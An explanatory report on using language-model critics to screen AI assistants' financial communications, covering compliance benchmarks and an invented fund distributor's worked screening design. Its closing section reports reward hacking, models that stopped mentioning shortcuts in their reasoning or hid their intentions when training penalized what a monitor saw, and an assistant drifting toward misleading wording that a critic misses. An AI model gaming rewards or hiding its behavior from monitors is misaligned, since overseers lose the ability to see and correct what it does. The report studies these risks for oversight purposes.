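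Real social media posts gave a similar result. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, gave three small models 1,143 Instagram posts by influencers registered in the Netherlands. They removed explicit labels such as "#ad" and asked the models which posts were advertising. They reported the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

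**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

The best F1 score was 0.93, compared with 0.88 for a simple word-frequency classifier. On 95 posts that the human experts found ambiguous, the better models' scores fell by more than 10 points, and the simple classifier's fell by more than 30.

Giving the models the text of the Dutch advertising code didn't reliably help them find advertising. The recall of OpenAI's gpt-5-nano fell from 91% with only the names of the codes to 86% with their full text and explanatory notes, while its precision rose by one point. But two assistants with legal training found the models' explanations more helpful when the models had the text, rating them between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5, compared with about 3.3 without it.

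A firm that judged its critic by these explanations could therefore think it was catching more violations when it was catching fewer. The explanations also had serious faults. A senior legal scholar examined four of them and compared their reasoning to a rather weak first-year law student's.

### Small specialized critics and large general models

Training on a particular set of rules can make up for a model's small size. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents to create training examples for an eight-billion-parameter model. It matched questions that sought help with a violation to compliant questions in similar words, such as how to fabricate financial statements and how to identify fabricated ones. This made it harder for the model to rely on suspicious vocabulary.

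Three financial experts labeled 1,020 other questions and an AI model's answer to each. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last row is calculated from the share of violations, which was 73% among the questions and 31% among the answers.

| Critic | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model | 79 | 64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74 | 64 |
| FinGuard's base model before training | 17 | 23 |
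| A program that flags everything | 84 | 47 |

The scores for questions are less impressive than they look, because violations were so common that flagging every question would have scored higher than both large models. The scores for answers are more useful, and judging answers is closer to output screening. On answers, FinGuard scored clearly higher than the larger models and than flagging everything would have.

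The small model had an advantage, because the team created its training examples and the test in the same way, while the large models received no special training. The comparison therefore shows how much a firm can gain by training a critic on examples that resemble its own material, but not that a small model is better at applying financial regulation in general.

FinGuard's scores also varied by subject. On questions, it scored 96 on data security, where the rules are mostly procedural and clearly defined, but 82 on corruption, where a critic often has to judge intent. About 9% of answers with a violation followed an acceptable question, so a system that screened only customers' questions would miss them.

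The team also adapted FinGuard to ten policy documents from new sources, without any human-labeled training examples, and its F1 score on questions about them rose from 68 to 94. But all 100 test questions were violations, so false alarms were impossible and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. The scores therefore mean that FinGuard found 52% of the violations before the adaptation and 88% afterward, but they don't show whether it also became too quick to flag acceptable questions.

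Newer models have had mixed results on a different financial task. In late September 2026, *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on simulated trading records. Half of the 900 marked records were part of a market manipulation scheme, and the models had to decide whether each one was.

| Critic | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 60% |
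| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Fable | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 63% |
| Simple statistical classifier | 90% | 90% |

The classifier was trained on 900 labeled records, while the language models had no examples. The simulator also produced each scheme from a fixed template, which suits a program that looks for regular patterns. Real manipulation would be less predictable, but the result is a good reason to try a simple program first when a violation has a clear pattern.

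The precision figures would be much lower in real records, where manipulation is rare. Kimi K3's results imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the innocent records. If only 1% of records were part of a scheme, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

Some of the models' apparent skill came from clues that a real reviewer might not have. When Luo and colleagues replaced account names that hinted at a trader's role with neutral ones, F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 points. A critic that reviews marketing could rely on similar shortcuts, such as approving an answer because it names a well-known fund company. Swapping the company's name and checking whether the verdict changes would reveal this.

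Luo and colleagues also asked the models to audit 256 orders that an older DeepSeek model had placed in a trading simulation. The simulator had rejected half of them. The models never approved an order that broke a daily price limit or a ban on selling shares bought the same day. Every order they wrongly approved exceeded the trader's cash, holdings or borrowing limit. A critic can catch such an order only by checking it against the state of the account.

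### Agreement with human experts

When people disagree about the right verdict, a critic's accuracy depends partly on whose judgment counts as correct. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 120 invented excerpts from companies' technical documents. Three people with legal training rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each excerpt was to comply with a particular article of the European Union's AI Act. Ten language models then did the same.

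Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini, for example, rated excerpts above the median in 54% of cases and below it in only 2%. The experts themselves agreed only moderately, partly because one tended to be strict and another generous. Closeness to their median is therefore good evidence that a model judges like a typical member of the group, but weaker evidence that its judgments are correct.

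The team told another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical. This reduced its bias but worsened its agreement with the experts in other ways, including how it ranked the excerpts. Moving the threshold would not change the ranking, so a firm with a lenient critic should try that before rewriting the critic's instructions.

### Which kinds of violation critics catch

These results can be related to the four kinds of violation in securities marketing, although no published test covers all four.

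| Kind of violation | Closest evidence | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing item | ASA's model was strong on definite rules, and FinGuard did best on procedural ones | High recall, if the critic knows when the item is required |
| Factual error | In the trading audit, all mistaken approvals involved account limits | Good results only with the source data and reliable arithmetic |
| Misleading whole | Sarkar's judge had 96% and 74% accuracy on ordinary promotions, but 27% on one standard when they contained reassuring phrases | Uneven results that depend on the standard and the wording |
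| Product-terms error | No direct test | Unknown, but probably low without the product's documents |

For missing items, a firm may need a language model only to decide when an item is required.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem that automated judges can detect promotions that mislead as a whole. Sarkar's judge saw only the text of each promotion, so it could detect an unbalanced presentation but not an omitted fact that the text didn't hint at, such as the Quillmere fund's 22% loss. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) addresses part of this gap with cases based on enforcement actions over misleading company reports. It tests whether a model can detect that a report hides important context or gives the wrong reason for a company's results. Earlier tests mostly checked facts, figures and explicit rules.

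A firm could test for product-terms errors by giving the critic a claim that is true of most municipal bond funds, once with the prospectus of a fund that holds only tax-free bonds and once with Quillmere's. The critic should approve the claim the first time and reject it the second. If it approves the claim both times, it is relying on general knowledge instead of the prospectus.

### Errors shared by the author model and the critic

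An author model and a critic can make the same mistake for the same reason. If both learned from text that repeatedly calls income from municipal bond funds tax-free, the author model can make the false claim about Quillmere's fund and the critic can pass it. The risk is greatest when one model does both jobs, but it remains when the models come from different companies, because they learn from much of the same public text.

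Tests with planted violations can hide a critic's failure to catch misconceptions it shares with the author model. Suppose an author model makes 100 errors, of which 60 are slips, such as misreading a figure, and 40 are misconceptions that the critic mostly shares. If the critic catches 80% of the slips and 10% of the misconceptions, it catches 52 errors, for a recall of 52%. A tester who planted only slips would report a recall of 80%.

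The benchmarks provide little evidence of how often this happens. In Sarkar's test, the same model wrote and judged the promotions, so Sarkar added a second judge from a different family of models. Sarkar measured the judges' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. On ordinary promotions, kappa was 0.85 for the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard and 0.49 for good outcomes. On the promotions with reassuring phrases, it fell to 0.16 for good outcomes.

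Sarkar concludes that the weakness lay in the judge, not the promotions. The low agreement also means that a second critic from another model family would not simply have repeated the first one's verdicts. But kappa doesn't show which judge was right, so a firm can't use it to estimate how many more violations the second critic would have caught.

AIReg-Bench shows no simple family pattern either. An OpenAI model wrote the excerpts, and OpenAI models were among both the closest to the experts (GPT-5) and the furthest from them (o3 mini). In both benchmarks, the model that wrote the text broke the rules because the researchers told it to. A model may write a false statement on request even if it would label that statement false when asked, so these tests can't measure misconceptions that the writing model and the critic share.

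An author model's explanation can also lead a critic to approve an error. In the audit of trading orders, Claude Fable wrongly approved eight of the 128 rejected orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When Luo and colleagues added the author model's reasoning and its statement about compliance, the number rose to 19. When they also told Claude Fable to check the order explicitly, the number fell to two. Claude Fable never wrongly rejected an acceptable order in any of these conditions, so it hadn't just become stricter. The effect on the other three models was too small to be clear.

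The author model's reasoning deserved little trust. In one case, the model noted that a share price had risen 15.4%, above the 10% daily limit, then tried to sell at that price and stated that the order complied. A critic that reads such a statement before judging is like a nurse who knows a colleague's answer before double-checking it. A firm can make the check more independent by giving the critic the author model's answer and the evidence but not its reasoning.

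To measure shared errors, a firm needs mistakes that its author model made on its own. The firm can have people check a random sample of the model's answers against the product documents, then run the critic on the errors they find. If the critic catches far fewer of these than of the planted violations, the two models probably tend to miss the same errors. Choosing a critic from another developer may help, but supplying better evidence could help more. A critic that shares the misconception about municipal bond funds can still correct it after reading Quillmere's list of holdings. Without that list, even an unrelated model has no evidence against the claim.

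## A worked design for screening a financial assistant's answers

Suppose Quillmere, the invented fund distributor, gives its brokerage customers an AI assistant that writes 100,000 answers a day. About 1% of the answers, or 1,000, break the content standards. Quillmere wants to stop as many of these as it can and estimate how many it misses.

### Sorting answers into risk tiers

Quillmere sorts the answers into three tiers based on the signs of risk that software can detect. The critic reads every answer, so the tier determines only how closely it checks each one.

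| Tier | Share of answers | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About half | Balances, order status, branch hours | A program compares figures with the account records, and the critic reads the text |
| Middle | About 40% | What a bond fund is, how a retirement account works | The critic reads the answer with the rules and examples |
| High | About 10% | Returns, taxes, comparisons, anything based on the customer's finances | The critic also gets the product facts and the whole conversation, and uses a lower threshold |

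The low tier resembles the mainly factual, software-generated alerts, such as balances and order updates, that FINRA asked firms about in Notice 26-14. A language model can still word a correct balance badly, for example by calling money "available" before a sale has settled.

The router has to read the answer as well as the question. If a customer asks what a certificate of deposit is, the question is middle-tier, but the answer belongs in the high tier if it goes on to suggest a bond fund instead.

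Recommendations need separate treatment. According to FINRA's FAQ, a broker-dealer that uses AI to recommend a security to a retail customer must comply with Regulation Best Interest, the SEC rule that requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest. A critic can't judge compliance from the answer's wording, because it depends on the customer's goals and the alternatives. Quillmere therefore tells the assistant not to recommend investments and to offer a conversation with a registered representative, so the critic only has to detect any recommendations the assistant makes anyway.

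### What the critic receives

For each product, Quillmere keeps a dated fact sheet listing its fees, tax treatment, yearly returns, largest loss and current holdings. When an answer names the municipal bond fund, the system looks up the sheet by the fund's identifier, so it doesn't rely on a search program to find the right page of a long prospectus. The critic doesn't receive the author model's reasoning, which could lead it to accept a mistake.

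The critic checks each rule separately, and Quillmere has to combine the results. Agaram Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration*, describe one way to do this in a system that eBay uses to write summaries of evidence for payment disputes. Each check gives the text a score *g* between 0 and 1, and eBay gives each check a weight *w*:

**compliance score = sum of (*w* × *g*) ÷ sum of *w***

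An average score is easy to adjust, but it can hide a serious failure. If Quillmere averaged ten equally weighted checks, an answer that failed only the check for misleading omissions would score 90%. Quillmere instead blocks any answer that fails a serious check.

The eBay system also writes several candidates and stops when one scores high enough. It sends low-scoring and high-risk cases to a person. A typical run makes five attempts within 20 seconds and reaches "91% compliance," which appears to be the system's own score rather than an independent finding.

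Quillmere doesn't retry when an answer is flagged, because each new attempt would give a false claim another chance to pass, as in a critique-and-revise loop. The answer stays blocked, and the customer gets a fallback message.

### An ordinary day

Suppose the critic's recall is 80% and its false alarm rate is 2%.

| | Violations | Compliant answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
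| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
| Released | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |

Only 29% of the flags are right, because compliant answers outnumber violations by 99 to one. The critic cuts the escape rate from 1% to about 0.2%, but it also blocks acceptable answers to 1,980 customers a day.

In the fallback message, the assistant says that it can't confirm the answer, links to the product's official documents and offers a conversation with a representative. Under the interpretation in Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, a standard message like this is probably a retail communication. It promotes nothing, so it may not need a principal's approval before use, but getting approval for one short message is easy.

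### Human review of flagged answers

People read the flagged answers afterward to find out which flags were right, but they can't release the originals. If they could, and they recognized only 60% of the violations, they would release 320 of the 800 that the critic had caught. The number of violations that get through would rise from 200 to 520 a day, so human review would make the system much worse.

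Quillmere mixes the flagged answers with samples of released ones and hides the critic's verdict until the reader has decided. This makes the reader's judgment more independent, though readers may still guess that an answer about performance was flagged. Mixing also makes violations more common in the queue, where about 22% of items contain them, compared with about one in 500 in a random sample of released answers.

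Reviewers will also disagree. When three financial experts separately labeled the questions and answers for Dou and colleagues' benchmark, their initial agreement was 86.9%. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and dropped 30 of the 1,050 items because they couldn't settle them. Quillmere therefore has a second person independently read a tenth of the queue, and adds disputed cases to the written standard after resolving them.

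The table assumes that each reading takes three minutes, each conversation takes ten, and a quarter of the customers who get the fallback ask to speak to someone.

| Work | Items a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 2,780 | 139 |
| Random sample of released answers | 500 | 25 |
| Sample from the high tier | 500 | 25 |
| Seeded violations | 25 | 1 |
| Second readings | 380 | 19 |
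| Conversations with representatives | 695 | 116 |

This takes about 46 people working seven hours each. Reading all 100,000 answers would take more than 700 people. False alarms cause much of the work, and halving them would remove the need for seven readers and many of the conversations.

### Sampling the answers that get through

The random sample provides an estimate of the escape rate. A reader with 60% recall who checks 500 released answers each day finds an average of about 0.6 violations a day and has a 46% daily chance of finding at least one.

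One day's result provides little information, but results can be pooled over many days. Suppose the readers find 18 violations among the 15,000 answers they read in 30 days. Correcting for their 60% recall gives 30 violations, or 0.2% of the answers, which implies about 195 escapes a day. The true number could plausibly be between about 115 and 310.

The second sample is for finding problems that Quillmere can fix. Suppose the high tier supplies a tenth of the released answers, about 9,720, and 70% of the escapes, or 140. A sample of 500 from that tier contains about seven violations, and the reader finds about four of them, seven times as many as in the random sample for the same amount of reading.

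Quillmere still needs the random sample, because if it sampled only from the high tier, it would never discover that a change to the assistant had made the assistant's general explanations misleading.

### What happens when recall is weaker

The next table keeps the false alarm rate at 2%, the readers' recall at 60%, and the assumed share of escapes in the high tier at 70%.

| Critic's recall | Flagged | Share of flags that are right | Escapes | Found in random sample | Found in high-tier sample |
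|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,880 | 31% | 100 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2,780 | 29% | 200 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 2,580 | 23% | 400 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| 40% | 2,380 | 17% | 600 | 1.8 | 12.9 |

A drop in the number of blocked answers could mean that the assistant has improved or that the critic is missing more bad answers. When the critic's recall falls from 80% to 60%, twice as many bad answers escape, but the number of flags falls by only 7%, which someone watching the daily totals might not notice.

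The sample results can also be misleading, because readers miss some violations. Finding 0.6 a day could mean that 200 violations escape daily and readers catch 60% of those in the sample, or that 400 escape and readers catch 30%. Quillmere therefore also has to measure its readers' recall.

### Seeding the critic and the readers

Quillmere tests the critic every day on 400 seeded answers, 100 for each of the four kinds of violation, in a copy of the system that can't send anything to customers. If the critic catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points overall and eight for each kind. Adding more seeds is easy, but they are only useful if they differ. Four hundred versions of one false tax claim would mostly test whether the critic can detect that claim.

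The readers get 25 seeded answers a day, or 750 a month, mixed into their queue. These should be violations that the critic has passed, because the readers' recall matters most for the answers the critic lets through. Violations that the critic can catch are probably easier for people to catch too, so if Quillmere seeded only those, it would overestimate its readers' recall and underestimate how many violations escape.

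Quillmere also reuses the assistant's own errors as seeds. The two samples turn up about five a day.

### Records and re-testing

For each answer, Quillmere stores the conversation, the critic's verdict and reason, and what the customer finally saw. It also stores the versions of the author model, the critic, the rules and the product fact sheet. Over three years, these records cover about 110 million answers.

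The eBay system logs similar details, including the number of attempts, rejection reasons and the version of its settings. The record also needs free text. Agaram Sundar and Morabia estimate that eBay's reviewers wrote comments in about 574 of 770 reviews but ticked a box for a specific problem in only about 77. They conclude that a dashboard of ticked boxes would leave out much of what the reviewers noticed.

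Quillmere repeats its tests whenever it changes the author model, the critic, the rules or the product facts.

- **A new author model** first serves 5% of customers, or 5,000 answers a day. If its violation rate is 3% instead of 1%, the critic will flag about 217 of those answers instead of 139, which is easy to spot within a few days. If the new errors are ones the critic can't recognize, the number of flags won't rise, so the readers also take extra samples from the new model.
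- **A new critic** runs alongside the old one for a week without affecting what customers see. People read a sample of the answers on which the two disagree. Answers that both pass still need the ordinary samples.
- **A new rule**, such as the one on projections, means running the same test answers under the old and new versions.
- **A new fact**, such as the bond fund's sale of its taxable holdings, has to reach the fact sheet before the critic reads another answer about the fund's taxes.

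Quillmere can rerun stored questions through any version of the models, which it can't do with a principal who has already seen the material. It has to keep some test questions out of training, or good results may only show that a model has learned those particular questions.

### How author models differ from human authors

The securities rules assume a person writes something and another person reads it before many customers see the same text. The assistant writes for one customer at a time. "You could lose some money in a bad year" may be a fair warning to someone saving for a distant retirement but a poor one to someone who needs the money next spring, so a principal can't approve the sentence once for every customer. The critic has to check each answer against the conversation, within seconds.

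Quillmere's design does more than the law requires here. Many of the answers probably count as correspondence, as Bloomberg Tax notes about single exchanges, so the firm could legally check them after the customer reads them.

A careful broker may hold back a doubtful claim because brokers who mislead customers can be fired, fined or barred from the industry. A model holds no license, and although Quillmere can retrain it or switch it off, a sanction works only through the people responsible for it. FINRA's 2026 proposal would let firms consider the qualifications of whoever supervises, validates or reviews an AI tool. Quillmere goes further and has a named principal approve each version of the assistant, with the authority to withdraw it.

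The assistant may also repeat the same error to everyone who asks. Brokers' errors usually vary more, so one broker may misunderstand the fund's taxes while a colleague gets them right.

Suppose 120 of the 200 daily escapes are the same false claim that the bond fund's income is free from federal tax. The high-tier sample of 500 would contain about six of them. If readers had an independent 60% chance of noticing each one, they would find at least one on nearly 98% of days. The random sample would take about a week to give them a 92% chance of finding one. Once someone finds one, Quillmere can search its records for the others and correct the fact sheet or the assistant's instructions, which would remove more than half of its escapes.

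This makes sampling more useful than you would guess from the number of violations it finds, but it also makes a shared blind spot more harmful. If none of the readers knows about the taxable bonds, the claim will reach 120 customers a day until someone complains, and customers are unlikely to complain before their tax bills arrive.

Because software can check every answer, Quillmere can also run an improved critic on the last 90 days of answers, about nine million, and contact customers who received a false one. At a 2% false alarm rate, this would produce about 180,000 false alarms, so a search limited to one fund or one claim is more practical.

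### Reviewer feedback as a training signal

A good comment can teach a human author something useful for later work. For example, a writer who learns that part of the fund's income is taxable can correct the next brochure without help. FINRA argues that its review letters help new firms understand its standards and develop better procedures, although it gives no before-and-after figures.

People can also learn what a particular reviewer lets through. A marketing team that gets fewer objections when it adds a disclaimer may start adding one everywhere, even where the disclaimer corrects nothing.

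Training on a critic's verdicts can push a model the same way, with far more feedback. Quillmere's critic produces 100,000 verdicts a day. Using them as a reward would favor any wording that passed. Some of that wording would be more accurate, but some would just be misleading in ways the critic is less likely to catch. FINRA warns more generally that a poorly designed reward could lead an AI agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets.

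Google reported a related problem in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

Google's researchers studied this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

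In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from whatever assigned the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning, rather than training in general, made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

In Google's run, the reasoning was evidence of the behavior, so training removed the evidence and left the behavior in place. Screening a financial assistant's answers is different because Quillmere's customers read the answer itself. If training removes a false tax claim from the answer, the customer is better off whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. And a critic that only blocks answers doesn't change the author model if its verdicts aren't used for training.

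The problem returns if Quillmere trains the assistant on those verdicts, because the critic only approximates the standard. After enough penalties for comparing the bond fund with savings accounts, the assistant might write that "many retirees would rather not leave their cash idle," which leaves much the same impression but is harder for the critic to detect.

Suppose such training cuts violations from 1,000 to 400 a day, but most of those left are of the harder kind, and the critic's recall falls from 80% to 25%. The number it misses then rises from 200 to 300 a day, even though the drop in the number it catches, from 800 to 100, looks like a great success.

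The random sample would be slow to reveal this, because in a month the readers would find about 28 violations instead of 19, a difference that chance could explain. The high-tier sample would show it more clearly, with about 190 violations instead of 130, as long as the readers recognized the violations despite the new wording.

There is still a good case for training on critiques, because blocking answers doesn't stop the assistant from repeating its mistakes, and every correct flag leaves a customer without an answer. If training halved the violations and the critic's recall stayed at 80%, escapes would fall to 100 a day and 400 fewer customers a day would get the fallback.

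Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's constitutional AI trained a model on its own revised answers. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward could produce more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure was light. With more pressure, the models learned to hide their intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz explains this result in *The Most Forbidden Technique* and concludes that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior, because training will teach the model to defeat it.

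Applied strictly, that rule would stop Quillmere from training on its critic's verdicts. Such a ban is clearly sensible for any monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning, but it may be too strict for a critic that reads answers, provided Quillmere has another way to measure what the critic misses.

Corrected answers are a safer form of feedback because they don't reward the assistant for whatever gets past the critic. A person checks the flagged claim against the fact sheet and writes a better version, and Quillmere trains the assistant to imitate it. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes it as a high-leverage point for changing how Google's Gemini models behave. But if people correct only what the critic flags, the assistant will keep the errors that the critic misses.

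Quillmere can deal with this by adding corrected violations from its samples to the training data. The readers find roughly 150 violations a month. If Quillmere trains on half and keeps the rest for testing, it can see whether the assistant has stopped making similar mistakes or only those it was shown. It should also keep a second critic and one group of readers out of training, and compare their findings from before and after it.

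Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Quillmere may eventually be able to use such a method to check whether the critic's verdicts make the assistant more likely to add disclaimers that correct nothing. If they do, the firm could change the reward before customers see those answers.
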